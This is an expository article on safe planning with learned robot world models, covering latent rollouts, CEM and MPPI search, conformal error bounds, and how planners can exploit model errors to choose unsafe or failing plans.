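# Safe planning with learned world models: keeping plans out of unsafe regions

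## How an agent plans with a learned world model

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. A robot can use it to try out different sequences of actions before moving, then carry out the one predicted to end nearest its goal. Researchers have built such models for arms that push and lift objects, for vehicles, and for materials like rope and loose grain, whose physics is hard to write down as equations. Safe planning also requires the robot to avoid certain outcomes on the way, such as a collision, a spill, or an arm bent past its allowed angle. A score that measures only the distance to the goal leaves those outcomes out, so the planner has to account for them separately, using predictions from a model that makes mistakes.

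Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built an early system of this kind in *World Models*. They recorded 10,000 runs of random driving in a simulated car race and trained three components on the task. The first compressed each video frame into 32 numbers. The second predicted the next 32 numbers from the current ones, the action, and a running memory. The third, a linear controller with 867 parameters, turned the 32 numbers and the memory into steering, acceleration and braking. The system averaged 906 points over 100 random trials, above the 900 at which the task counts as solved. In a second experiment, with a shooting game, they trained the controller entirely inside the model's predictions and then used it in the actual game.

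That controller is a fixed rule that maps each state to an action. A planner instead searches for a new action sequence while the robot is running, so an engineer can change the goal or add a constraint without retraining the model.

### Encoder, latent state and rollout

Most of these systems have two networks. The encoder takes an observation $o_t$, usually a camera image, and returns the latent state $z_t$, a list of numbers that stands for the scene. The predictor takes the latent state and an action $a_t$ and returns an estimate of the next latent state:

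$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t).$$

The hat marks a predicted quantity. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) encodes an image of 224 × 224 pixels as 192 numbers. The encoder has about 5 million parameters and the predictor about 10 million, and training both takes a few hours on a single graphics processor (GPU). The training data are images and actions from recorded runs, without rewards or labels. Training adjusts both networks to keep $\lVert \mathrm{pred}(\mathrm{enc}(o_t), a_t) - \mathrm{enc}(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2$ small, so that the prediction is close to the encoder's output for the actual next image.

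One prediction looks one step ahead. To look further, the planner feeds each prediction back in as the next input. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) writes this chain, the rollout, in one line (with the symbols adapted):

$$\hat z_{k+i} = \mathrm{pred}(\hat z_{k+i-1}, a_{k+i-1}), \qquad i = 1, \dots, H, \qquad \hat z_k = \mathrm{enc}(o_k).$$

The camera supplies only the first state. The model predicts each later state from the one before it, so errors accumulate as the horizon $H$ grows. Maes and colleagues decoded predicted latent states into images for a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The images preserved the scene layout and the cube's path, but finer details such as the gripper's orientation became less accurate at longer horizons. To plan further ahead with fewer predictions, the researchers had each model step cover five consecutive robot actions,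 so a five-step rollout spans 25 actions.

A single image does not show speed. A photograph of a car one metre from a wall can look the same whether the car is moving slowly or fast. Some systems therefore give the predictor several past frames. In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) measured a success rate of 0.76 with one frame of history and 0.92 with three on Push-T, a benchmark in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target pose. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) instead append to the latent state its change since the previous frame and, if needed, the change in that change. The enlarged state is meant to hold all the history that the next prediction needs.

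### Models that redraw the image and models that do not

An encoder that learns together with its predictor needs some pressure to keep useful information. The older approach, which Ha and Schmidhuber used, is to train the model to reconstruct its observations. PlaNet also does this, pairing latent prediction with a decoder trained to reconstruct the observation accurately from the latent state (Huang, 2026, *VJEPA*). Its successor, Dreamer, adds a policy, which is a fixed rule for choosing actions, and trains it by reinforcement learning inside the latent space.

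A newer approach drops the decoder. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts only the latent state of the next image (its embedding), and training never compares pixels. Much of an image is irrelevant to the task or unpredictable, and a model that has to redraw the image uses capacity on those details. But without a decoder, training can collapse, meaning that the encoder maps every image to the same latent state, so the prediction is always perfect and the model is useless. Zhou and colleagues avoid collapse by using a frozen encoder, DINOv2, a vision network already trained on a very large image collection, and training only the predictor. LeWorldModel trains both parts from scratch and adds a penalty that pushes the latent states, taken together, towards a bell-shaped distribution, which identical latent states cannot match.

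How much reconstruction matters for planning is less settled than the trend suggests. Zhou and colleagues compared their model with DreamerV3 on reaching a goal specified by an image. DreamerV3 was marginally ahead on two simple navigation tasks (1.00 against 0.98 and 0.96), but on Push-T it reached 0.30 against their 0.90. But they trained DreamerV3 without the reward signal it normally learns from, so the result is little evidence of how Dreamer performs in its usual setting. In a cleaner test on their own model, letting a reconstruction loss flow into the predictor lowered success on Push-T from 0.92 to 0.80. This test isolates the change, but on only one task.

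Zhou and colleagues train a separate decoder so that people can see what the model predicts, but the planner never uses it. Safety methods exist for both families of model. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built their method once on a Dreamer-type reconstructing model and once on DINO-WM.

The embedding-only family is improving quickly. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to predict latent states and to propose actions, then uses the predictions to evaluate the proposals. It reports 89.7% success on tasks with much physical contact, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPA planners. On tasks with distant goals, success rose from 10.9% to 46.2%, so more than half of attempts still fail.

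### Planning a few steps, then planning again

A planner needs a score for each rollout. The common choice for goal-reaching is to encode a picture of the desired outcome, $z_g = \mathrm{enc}(o_g)$, and to measure how far the last predicted state is from it:

$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2 .$$

The planner looks for the actions $a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}$ that make $C$ small. Most systems use receding-horizon planning, also known as model predictive control (MPC). They plan $H$ steps, execute the first, take a new image, and plan again from there, which lets them correct for prediction errors along the way. Zhou and colleagues compared this with executing the whole sequence without replanning. Replanning raised the success rate from 0.80 to 0.98 in a maze, from 0.74 to 0.96 on a task with a wall and a door, and from 0.86 to 0.90 on Push-T.

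In practice, some planners execute more than the first action before replanning. Lee, Lee and Choi (2026), in *Stuck in Place*, execute one block of five actions before they replan. Maes and colleagues execute the entire plan of 25 actions before they take a new observation. Between observations, a robot can only use its old predictions to detect that it is drifting towards an obstacle. A longer planning horizon reveals hazards earlier, but it requires more computation and makes the predictions less reliable.

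The way plans are scored also affects safety. The cost $C$ depends only on the last state. Lee and colleagues score every predicted state, but their default weights put 51% on the final state and about 3% on the one the robot will actually reach before it replans. A collision halfway along the route barely changes either score if the route ends in the right place.

### Searching for the action sequence

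The cross-entropy method, or CEM, is the standard search in this literature. With the settings of Maes and colleagues, one round runs as follows.

1. Draw 300 action sequences from a normal distribution. At the start its mean is zero and its variance one.
2. Roll each sequence out in the world model and compute its cost.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, the "elites".
4. Set the mean and variance of the distribution to those of the elites.

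The planner repeats the round up to 30 times on Push-T and 10 times elsewhere, then returns the final mean as the plan. Thirty rounds of 300 five-step sequences require 45,000 single-step predictions for one plan, so the method is practical only if each prediction is fast. DINO-WM took 53 seconds on one GPU for a smaller search of ten rounds with 100 sequences each. LeWorldModel, which represents an image with about 200 times fewer tokens, plans in under a second.

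CEM is not guaranteed to find the best plan, and it gets harder to use as the number of action dimensions grows. It also returns an average of the elite plans without first rolling out that average, which matters near obstacles. If half the elites pass a post on the left and half on the right, their average runs into the post. Later rounds tend to settle on one side, but the algorithm doesn't check that they have.

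Model predictive path integral control, MPPI for short, keeps all the samples and weights them. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (2015) introduced the algorithm, and Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, used a refined version to drive a one-fifth-scale car aggressively round a dirt track for more than 1,700 laps. The planner starts from its current plan $u_0, \dots, u_{H-1}$. It draws $K$ random perturbations $\epsilon^{(k)}$ of that plan, rolls each perturbed plan out, and records its cost $J^{(k)}$. It then gives every sample a weight that falls off exponentially with cost and shifts the plan by the weighted average of the perturbations. In the compact form of *Sampling at Scale* (2026), with Williams and colleagues' $\lambda$ and their subtraction of the lowest cost for numerical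 stability:

$$w_k = \frac{\exp\!\big(-(J^{(k)} - J_{\min})/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{r} \exp\!\big(-(J^{(r)} - J_{\min})/\lambda\big)}, \qquad u_t \leftarrow u_t + \sum_{k} w_k\, \epsilon^{(k)}_t .$$

Suppose three samples have costs of 10, 12 and 20. With $\lambda = 2$, their weights are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005, so the worst sample has little effect on the update. With $\lambda = 20$, the weights are about 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24, which is close to a plain average. After the update, the robot executes the first action. The planner then shifts the remaining actions forward by one step and uses them as the starting guess for the next round, which is called a warm start.

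Williams and colleagues used an estimate of the car's physical state, not images, but the search works the same way in a latent space. Their controller can sample 1,200 trajectories of 2.5 seconds each, 40 times a second, which takes about 4.8 million evaluations of the vehicle model per second. Because MPPI needs no derivatives, the cost function can have sudden jumps. An engineer can add a large penalty the moment a sampled path leaves the track, which reduces that path's weight to almost zero. MPPI still averages the remaining paths, so it can also steer into the post between two good routes.

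Gradient-based optimisation uses the fact that a neural network is differentiable. The planner rolls out one plan, computes how the cost would change with each action, and moves every action a small step downhill,

$$a_t \leftarrow a_t - \eta\, \frac{\partial C}{\partial a_t},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. This takes one rollout per update, where CEM takes hundreds. In DINO-WM it worked badly: when the robot executed the plan without replanning, gradient descent succeeded in 0.22 of the maze trials and 0.28 of the Push-T trials, against 0.80 and 0.86 for CEM. Nath and colleagues treat this as a matter of how one trains the model. They train on rollouts of several steps and add a term that straightens the paths of the latent states, so that the gradient points somewhere useful, and their safe planner relies on it.

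Lee and colleagues found a different problem with gradient planning. In 12 of their 15 block-pushing settings, at least 96% of the failures of a warm-started gradient planner were stalls, in which the block stayed in place while the model kept predicting progress. Because the planner started from its old plan and the scene had not changed, it returned nearly the same plan, typically with a relative change of only 7 to 8%. CEM produced new plans and the agent moved, but in three of the settings the block still stayed in place in 90 to 99% of CEM's failures. So the search method explains the repeated plans, and the model's wrong predictions explain much of the other stalling. These runs are incomplete episodes, in which the agent neither reaches the goal nor does any harm. Because a robot that never moves also never crashes, safety experiments have to count them separately.

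### The nominal problem and the safe problem

Safe planning starts with defining the failure set $\mathcal F$, the states that count as violations, such as every state in which the robot touches an obstacle. The set can be described with a margin function $\ell$ that is negative inside it and positive outside: $\mathcal F = \{ z : \ell(z) < 0 \}$. Nakamura and colleagues give a simple example in which a simulated car has to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. If the obstacle's centre is at the origin and the car is at $(p_x, p_y)$, the margin is $p_x^2 + p_y^2 - 0.5^2$. No such formula exists for a spill, so they train a classifier on labelled images to supply the margin.

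Staying out of $\mathcal F$ now is no promise about the next second. The car in the example always drives at 1 m/s and turns by at most 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest circle has a radius of 0.8 m. If it heads straight for the centre of the obstacle, some geometry shows that the tightest turn clears the edge only if it begins at least 0.52 m away from it. A car that is 0.4 m away has touched nothing and will crash whatever it does. Such a state is unrecoverable: it is outside the failure set, but no sequence of actions from it avoids the set. Nakamura and colleagues' physical example is an open bag of sweets. Once the robot has yanked the bottom of the bag up too fast, slowing down or tilting the bag no longer prevents the spill, even though no sweet has yet left the bag. (Their term "unsafe set" covers the unrecoverable states and the failure set together.)

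The two planning problems then differ in a few places.

| | Nominal problem | Safe problem |
|---|---|---|
| Choose | $a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}$ | $a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}$ |
| To minimise | $\lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$ | $\lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$ |
| Where | $\hat z_{k+1} = \mathrm{pred}(\hat z_k, a_k)$ | $\hat z_{k+1} = \mathrm{pred}(\hat z_k, a_k)$ for the plan, $z_{k+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_k, a_k) + e_k$ for the real robot |
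| Subject to | no safety condition | $\Pr\big(z_k \notin \mathcal F \text{ for all } k = 0, \dots, H\big) \ge 1 - \delta$ |

A nominal planner solves the problem in the left column, and a safe planner solves the one in the right column or an approximation of it. The term $e_k$ is the prediction error at step $k$, and $\delta$ is the chance of a violation that the designer accepts, say 5%. The safety condition applies to $z_k$, the state the encoder will output when the robot reaches step $k$, but the planner has only the prediction $\hat z_k$. A simpler safe planner ignores the prediction error and requires $\hat z_k \notin \mathcal F$, which protects the robot only to the extent that the model is accurate. Nath and colleagues' planner accounts for the error. It chooses a feedback controller along with the plan and surrounds each predicted state with a tube, a set that should contain the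 true state despite the error. The whole tube must stay outside the failure set.

The condition in the right-hand column has two gaps. First, it stops at step $H$, so a plan may satisfy it and still end in an unrecoverable state, one step before a crash. Preventing this requires a further condition on the last state, and finding which states are unrecoverable requires a separate calculation, called reachability analysis. Second, if the encoder maps a harmless scene and a harmful one to the same latent state, no condition on $z$ can separate them. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even an exact solution of their latent problem would assure safety only within the robot's learned representation of the world.

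### Split conformal prediction

The safe problem requires a bound on the error $e_k$, but a neural network does not provide one. Split conformal prediction can compute a bound from data without assuming anything about how the model works or how good it is.

The recipe starts with recorded transitions that the training never used. For each of the $n$ transitions, compute a calibration score, here the size of the prediction error:

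$$s_i = \lVert z_i^{+} - \mathrm{pred}(z_i, a_i) \rVert ,$$

where $z_i^{+}$ is the latent state that actually followed. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. For an accepted failure rate $\alpha$, take as the bound $q$ the score at rank

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Then the error on a new transition is at most $q$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, add that, ties aside, the probability exceeds $1-\alpha$ by no more than $1/(n+1)$, so the bound is not wastefully loose for the scores one has.

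With 99 held-out errors and a failure level of 5%, the rank is $100 \times 0.95 = 95$, and the bound is the 95th smallest error. If nothing distinguishes a new error from the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are sorted from smallest to largest. It is no larger than the 95th smallest old error exactly when it takes one of the first 95 places, which has a probability of 95%.

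By the same formula, a stricter level requires more data. Nath and colleagues divide the accepted failure rate of a whole plan by the number of steps, because the chance of failing at least once is at most the sum of the chances of failing at each step. For 5% over ten steps, each step gets 0.5%. With 99 scores, the rank is then $\lceil 99.5 \rceil = 100$, but there is no hundredth score, so the rule sets the bound to infinity. A finite bound requires at least 199 calibration transitions, and with exactly 199 the bound is the largest error among them.

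The counting argument requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old scores and the new one leaves their joint distribution unchanged. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) describes this as the test point having "no special status" among the calibration data. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but the method does not require independence, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. The bound's validity does not depend on the model's accuracy, but a poor model has large calibration errors and therefore a large bound, which may leave the planner with no acceptable plan.

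The guarantee also holds only on average, over both the draw of the calibration data and new transitions. *Robust Validation* (2020) explains that, as a result, the guarantee can fail as soon as the input distribution changes, and it never covers a particular input. For example, a guarantee of a 5% failure rate could still hold if every failure occurred when the gripper made contact.

Exchangeability is harder to justify for a planner than for ordinary prediction, because the planner's choice of actions determines which transitions the robot goes through, and these may not resemble the recorded ones. The bound also affects the errors it is meant to cover, since a different $q$ leads to different plans, which produce different errors. Nath and colleagues explicitly assume that the errors during execution are exchangeable. They support this assumption by calibrating on runs with randomised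 starts and goals that resemble the intended use, and by keeping the planned tubes inside the region of latent space that the calibration data cover.

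## Why a planner that seeks only the goal enters unsafe regions

A nominal planner can take a robot into the failure set for four reasons. Its objective may contain no term for the hazard. Its horizon may be too short for its predictions to include the danger. Its model may predict that an unsafe plan is safe. Or the encoder may have dropped the hazard from the latent state, leaving later components with no information about it. An engineer needs to know which of these happened, because a remedy for one usually does little for the others.

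| Cause | Sign in a failed run | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The objective omits the hazard | The predicted path already enters the failure set | Add the constraint and keep the model and the search; the violations should stop |
| The horizon is too short | The predictions were accurate and safe to the last step, but later replanning found no way out | Search in a simulator for a safe continuation from the plan's last state; replan from the same start with a longer horizon |
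| The model errs favourably | The predicted path is safe and the executed path is not | Replace the learned model with the simulator and keep the search, objective and horizon |
| The latent state has lost the hazard | The prediction matches the encoder's output, yet the real scene contains a violation | Train a small network to read the hazard from the encoder's output on real images |

The tests need true states, which a simulator can supply. They also need a way to tell whether a predicted latent state lies in the failure set, such as a decoder or a margin function.

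One accident can have several causes. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot approaching a partly hidden obstacle. The latent state loses the obstacle's location, the model predicts a clear path, the planner selects that path, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop.

### An objective without the hazard

The nominal cost function has no term for obstacles, so even a planner with a perfect model will drive through one if the route ends at the goal. Nath and colleagues make this easy to test, because deleting the safety terms from their optimisation and keeping the learned dynamics turns their safe planner into a nominal one. Running both versions from the same start shows the effect of the safety constraint alone.

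Scoring almost only the end of the plan, as Lee and colleagues do by default, makes the omission worse because the early steps barely affect the score. But moving weight to the early frames does not make a plan safe, since every term still measures distance to the goal. If the goal is 2 m straight ahead with a post halfway, a route around the post stays further from the goal along the way than the straight line does, so weighting all frames equally penalises the detour, while scoring only the last frame does not.

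Experiments on reaching goals show the same limit. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang found that scoring only the last frame of the planning horizon can make a good model look bad, because the controller replans before it reaches that frame. Scoring every frame recovered much of the lost performance on standard tasks. But on deceptive navigation tasks, their best single latent score reached only 26.5% success, while a planner that used intermediate waypoints reached 79 to 93% on a two-room task with a distant door.

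Lee and colleagues distinguished faulty objectives from faulty models by scoring each candidate plan twice, once on the frames that the model predicted and once on the frames that the simulator produced. They studied stalled runs, which are incomplete episodes rather than safety violations, but the method also applies to violations. Their candidates included simple plans, each a single straight movement followed by holding still. In pushing a T-shaped block, some stalls had a simple plan that would have succeeded. In 58% of these stalls, such a plan scored better than staying put on the simulated frames. This never happened on the model's frames, so the model was at fault. In a maze, the model predicted the score for staying put almost exactly, with a median error of −1%. But in at least 93% of the idle failures, no simple plan improved the score even on simulated frames, so the objective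 was at fault.

A more accurate world model does not fix a planner's bad objective. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a reproduction of LeWorldModel on a two-room navigation task. The planner reached 94% of the goals 25 steps away but 26% of those 100 steps away. Of three saved versions of the model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions did best on the distant goals.

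### A horizon that ends too early

Even a planner with the right constraint and an accurate model can fail when an unrecoverable state lies just beyond its last prediction. The simulated car from the previous section drives at 1 m/s and has to start its tightest turn at least 0.52 m before the obstacle. Suppose its planner predicts 0.4 seconds ahead. When the car is 0.52 m away, a plan to drive straight ends 0.12 m short of the obstacle, so every predicted state is outside the failure set. By the time the obstacle appears in the predictions, the car is at most 0.4 m away and cannot avoid it.

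The time between replans adds to the horizon the car needs. If it replans every 0.25 seconds, the last plan made in time may start between 0.52 and 0.77 m from the obstacle. The horizon must be at least 0.77 seconds for that plan to reveal the collision.

To test whether a plan that looked safe ended in an unrecoverable state, we can search in the simulator for any continuation from its last state that avoids the failure set. If the search finds one, the state was recoverable and something else caused the failure. Finding none is weaker evidence that the state was unrecoverable, because the search may have missed a safe continuation.

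A longer horizon takes more computing time and accumulates more prediction error. It also makes a planner that samples plans and rejects the unsafe ones less likely to find a safe plan, as Younger (2026) notes in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*. As an illustration, if each random action has an independent 90% chance of keeping the robot safe, a random plan of 10 steps has a 35% chance of being safe, and one of 30 steps has a 4% chance. Younger's planner therefore also scores the last state of a plan with a learned estimate of the reward that follows. The estimate is trained to exclude rewards after a violation, so a state that leads to a crash gets no credit for rewards after the crash.

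### How a search selects favourable errors

A planner ranks plans by what the model predicts. A plan can rank highly because it is good or because the model overestimates how good it is. The more plans the planner compares, the more overestimated ones it is likely to find.

Suppose a planner samples 1,000 plans, and all of them truly pass 10 cm inside the unsafe region. The model predicts the clearance $\hat c_i$ of each plan with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 cm:

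$$\hat c_i = -10 + \epsilon_i, \qquad \Pr(\hat c_i > 0) = \Pr(\epsilon_i > 10) = 1 - \Phi(2) \approx 0.023 ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. About 23 of the 1,000 plans will look safe, and a planner that requires a positive clearance picks one of those. With 10 candidates, the chance that at least one looks safe would be 21%. With 100 it is 90%, and with 1,000 it is practically certain.

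An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because the average error over all 1,000 plans is close to zero. Among the 23 plans that appear safe, the error averages about 12 cm and is never below 10 cm. The plan with the largest predicted clearance has an expected error of about 16 cm, so it appears to pass the hazard with 6 cm to spare. A bound that covers 95% of all errors would be 8.2 cm, which is too small for every one of the 23. Statistical guarantees therefore need special care when a planner selects among predictions.

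In this example, adding a safety buffer by requiring a predicted clearance of at least 10 cm reduces the expected number of plans that pass from 23 to 0.03. That figure assumes the errors have the same 5 cm spread for every plan. But a search often proposes actions unlike those in the training data, and the errors for those actions can be much larger.

Assuming independent errors is also unrealistic, because similar plans pass through similar states and so have similar errors. If any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the expected number of plans that look safe is still 23, but these plans come in clusters.

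| Correlation $\rho$ | Chance that at least one plan looks safe | Average number that look safe when any do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 100% | 23 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 35 |
| 0.9 | 15% | about 150 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 1,000 |

When the model's errors are correlated across plans, sampling more plans does less harm than when the errors are independent, and the planner less often picks a plan because of an error. But when it does, the other plans in the batch tend to share that error, so switching to one of them gives little protection. Replanning may not help either, because if the error comes from how the model represents a particular obstacle, it will recur at the next replan and on the next visit.

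### Early evidence that optimisers exploit their models

Ha and Schmidhuber met this problem in a shooting game where the agent has to dodge fireballs. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. In early experiments, the controller learned two tricks that worked in the model but not in the game. In some runs, it moved in a way that kept the monsters from ever firing, and in others it moved so that fireballs disappeared as they formed.

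Changing the temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model draws the next state, changed how hard the model was to exploit. At a temperature of 0.1, the controller survived 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the game, fewer than the 210 of an agent acting at random. At 1.15, it survived 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game. Raising the temperature to 1.30 lowered the game score to 753. So a high score inside a model is weak evidence of safety unless someone also tests the controller outside it. This experiment was an extreme case, though, because the controller received the model's internal memory as an input, which made the model's flaws easier to find.

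Planners can exploit errors in a learned model even when no controller is trained. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) compared planning with learned models to planning with the simulator itself, using the same type of search for five simulated bodies. The planner often overestimated its future reward with learned models, but rarely did with the simulator. In one task, where a cup has to catch a ball on a string, the planner tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. The model had predicted collisions between ball and cup correctly on recorded action sequences, but the search found a sequence for which it predicted no collision. Predictions near contacts were the most vulnerable to such exploitation, which matters for safety because many violations are contacts.

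Lutter and colleagues also found that a model's mean squared error was a poor predictor of how well a planner would perform using it. Averaging the reward over several models doubled the reward in the ball task but did not stop the planner from exploiting the models. For a humanoid body, every learned model failed, and the planner found actions that left the predicted body floating in mid-air.

### Counting plans that a longer search makes worse

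Benchmarks for current latent world models usually measure success with replanning, so a later correction can hide a bad plan. To test how often the plans themselves fail, Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran one search per problem and executed its current plan from the same start after every iteration. They call a plan adversarial when it reaches the goal in the model's prediction but misses it when executed. The name comes from adversarial examples in image recognition, which are inputs optimised to make a classifier confident and wrong.

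The main experiments use released models and the cross-entropy method (CEM) with 300 samples, 30 elites and 30 iterations. Each plan has 25 actions in five blocks, and the agent executes the whole plan without replanning. In Wall and TwoRoom the agent moves through a door between two rooms, and in Cube a robot arm moves a cube. The adversarial rate is the share of problems that the final plan fails, among those that the plan from at least one iteration solves.

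| Task and model | Solved at some iteration | Lost by the final plan | Adversarial rate | Final success with CEM | Final success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, DINO-WM | 122 of 148 | 64 | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Cube, LeWorldModel | 152 of 200 | 25 | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| TwoRoom, LeWorldModel | 165 of 200 | 12 | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |

On the Wall task, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. MPPI had an even higher adversarial rate on this task, losing 68% of the problems it had solved. Seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. The other six lost at most 8%, and CEM with DINO-WM lost none on Push-T or in a maze.

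Tian and colleagues also measured directly how much the search was selecting on model error. They executed 50 candidates from one iteration on Wall and compared their predicted costs with their true costs. At iteration 10, on average 85% of the predicted cost difference between two candidates was real. At iteration 20, only 44% was, so the search was selecting mostly on model error.

The 52% adversarial rate on Wall has a specific cause that other models may not share. In the released Wall data, the images show the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions record one. The model learned both rates and underestimates by half how far an action moves the agent, and the search exploited this error with oversized actions. Fine-tuning on corrected positions lowered the adversarial rate to 5% and raised success to 0.82. The model's validation error had been normal throughout,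 so nothing in its training would have revealed the problem to a user. Limiting actions to the range of the training data lowered the rate on Wall to 37% but left it at 16% on Cube, where the harmful plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

### The round-trip check

The predicted cost is no help in identifying these plans, because the search has already made it small. Tian and colleagues therefore check during planning whether a plan's actions agree with the states that the model predicts for them. For this check, they train a small inverse-dynamics network $g$ on real transitions to estimate the action that led from one latent state to the next.

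1. The world model rolls out a candidate plan.
2. The network reads an action back from each pair of consecutive predicted states.
3. The planner compares these with the actions in the plan and adds a penalty for the mismatch.

One step of these world models covers a block of five actions, and two states do not determine all five. On an open floor, one move of 1 followed by four of 0 ends in the same place as five moves of 0.2. The network therefore estimates only the sum of the block, $s(a_t)$. On TwoRoom it explained 96% of the variance of the sums in held-out data, while a network that estimated the single actions did no better than their average. The mismatch over a plan of $H$ blocks and the new cost are

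$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \lVert g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \rVert^2, \qquad \tilde C(a) = C(a) + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(C)}{\sigma(r)}\, r(a).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over the current iteration's candidates, which puts cost and mismatch on the same scale. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty can work without identifying every adversarial plan, as long as it is larger for adversarial plans than for good ones by enough to offset the lower costs the model wrongly predicts for them.

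The check lowered the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 10% without retraining the world model. It added 0.2% to planning time on Wall and 3.1% on Cube. On Wall, the check reached a success rate of 0.76, compared with 0.61 for penalising disagreement among five predictors, a common uncertainty signal. The largest gain was for MPPI with a third model, JEPA-WM, where the success rate rose from 0.56 to 0.94. Planners that had few adversarial plans did not reliably improve, and some did worse. CEM with JEPA-WM, for example, fell from 0.67 to 0.52 on Push-T. It makes sense to measure the adversarial rate first and add the check only if the rate is high.

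With replanning, the check raised success from 0.70 to 0.81 on Cube but only from 0.88 to 0.89 on Wall. The standard Wall procedure stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans deteriorate. Replanning can also make up for a poor first plan, but it cannot undo a collision, so the results without replanning are more relevant to safety.

These experiments count missed goals, not violations, and the check can fail to detect prediction errors involving obstacles. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a robot passes straight through a thin wall. The predicted movement agrees with the actions, so the inverse network recovers the right sum and the penalty stays small. The check can detect when a model misjudges how an action moves the robot, but it doesn't account for which places the robot must avoid.

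### Training on the plans that the planner makes

The other approach is to correct the model's predictions for the actions that the search proposes. Training data usually come from experts or other recorded behaviour, and a planner proposes actions outside that behaviour. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025) found that DINO-WM's predictions on Push-T were worse for the planner's action sequences than for expert ones. Two ways of fine-tuning the model removed this deficit.

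Online World Modeling uses the gradient planner to plan between the first and last states of a recorded trajectory. It runs the plan in the simulator, adds the planner's actions and the resulting states to the training set, trains the model on them, and repeats. The model thus learns what happens after actions whose outcomes it had predicted wrongly.

Adversarial World Modeling needs no simulator. It looks for small changes to the recorded latent states and actions that increase the prediction error most, and trains the model on those:

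$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E \Big[ \max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a} \big\lVert \mathrm{pred}_\theta(z_t + \delta_z,\, a_t + \delta_a) - z_{t+1} \big\rVert^2 \Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the predictor's parameters and fixed limits keep $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ small. One step along the sign of the gradient gives an approximate worst case, so the method costs about twice as much as ordinary training. It makes the planning cost smoother as a function of the actions, which helps gradient descent.

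The table gives success rates with replanning. The gradient planner uses Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes.

| Model and planner | Push-T | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DINO-WM, gradient planner | 76% | 68% | 80% |
| After online training, gradient planner | 76% | 88% | 80% |
| After adversarial training, gradient planner | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| Original DINO-WM, CEM | 92% | 90% | 82% |

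After adversarial training, the gradient planner matched or beat CEM run on the original model, and took about a tenth of the time. Online training helped only in the maze. Even there, CEM's success rate fell from 90% to 62% after online training when the agent executed its plan without replanning. Training on one search method's plans can apparently make the model worse for another.

Neither method is enough to make planning safe. Online training has to execute the plans that exploit the model, which can end in a spill in a real kitchen or a crash on a real road, so it needs a simulator or a setting where violations do no damage. *SAFER* (2026), a system for automated driving, avoids part of this risk by staging failures offline for an expert to annotate, and then refits its model on the states that the planner reaches. Adversarial training avoids execution, but it trains the model to predict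 the recorded next state even when the action is slightly changed, although the changed action would lead to a slightly different state. This teaches the model to ignore small changes, but at the edge of a hazard, a small change in the action can determine whether the robot touches it.

Lee and colleagues tried a smaller version, fine-tuning the model on one round of 379 executions by the planner itself. Success in pushing the T-shaped block rose from 53% to 68%, and to 79% when the planner also stored the model's errors during the current episode and used them to correct similar predictions. In the maze where the objective was at fault, the same kind of fine-tuning lowered success from 79% to 73%.

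### Separating model errors from search errors

Replacing the learned model with the simulator is the most direct way to test whether the model causes a planner's failures, and the test can show that it does not. *IMWM* (2026) reports such an experiment with the CEM budget unchanged. Success barely improved with the true dynamics, and on one task it was lower than with the learned model. The remaining failures occurred because the search never sampled a plan that would have worked. A safe planner can fail in the same way if safe plans exist but it samples none of them.

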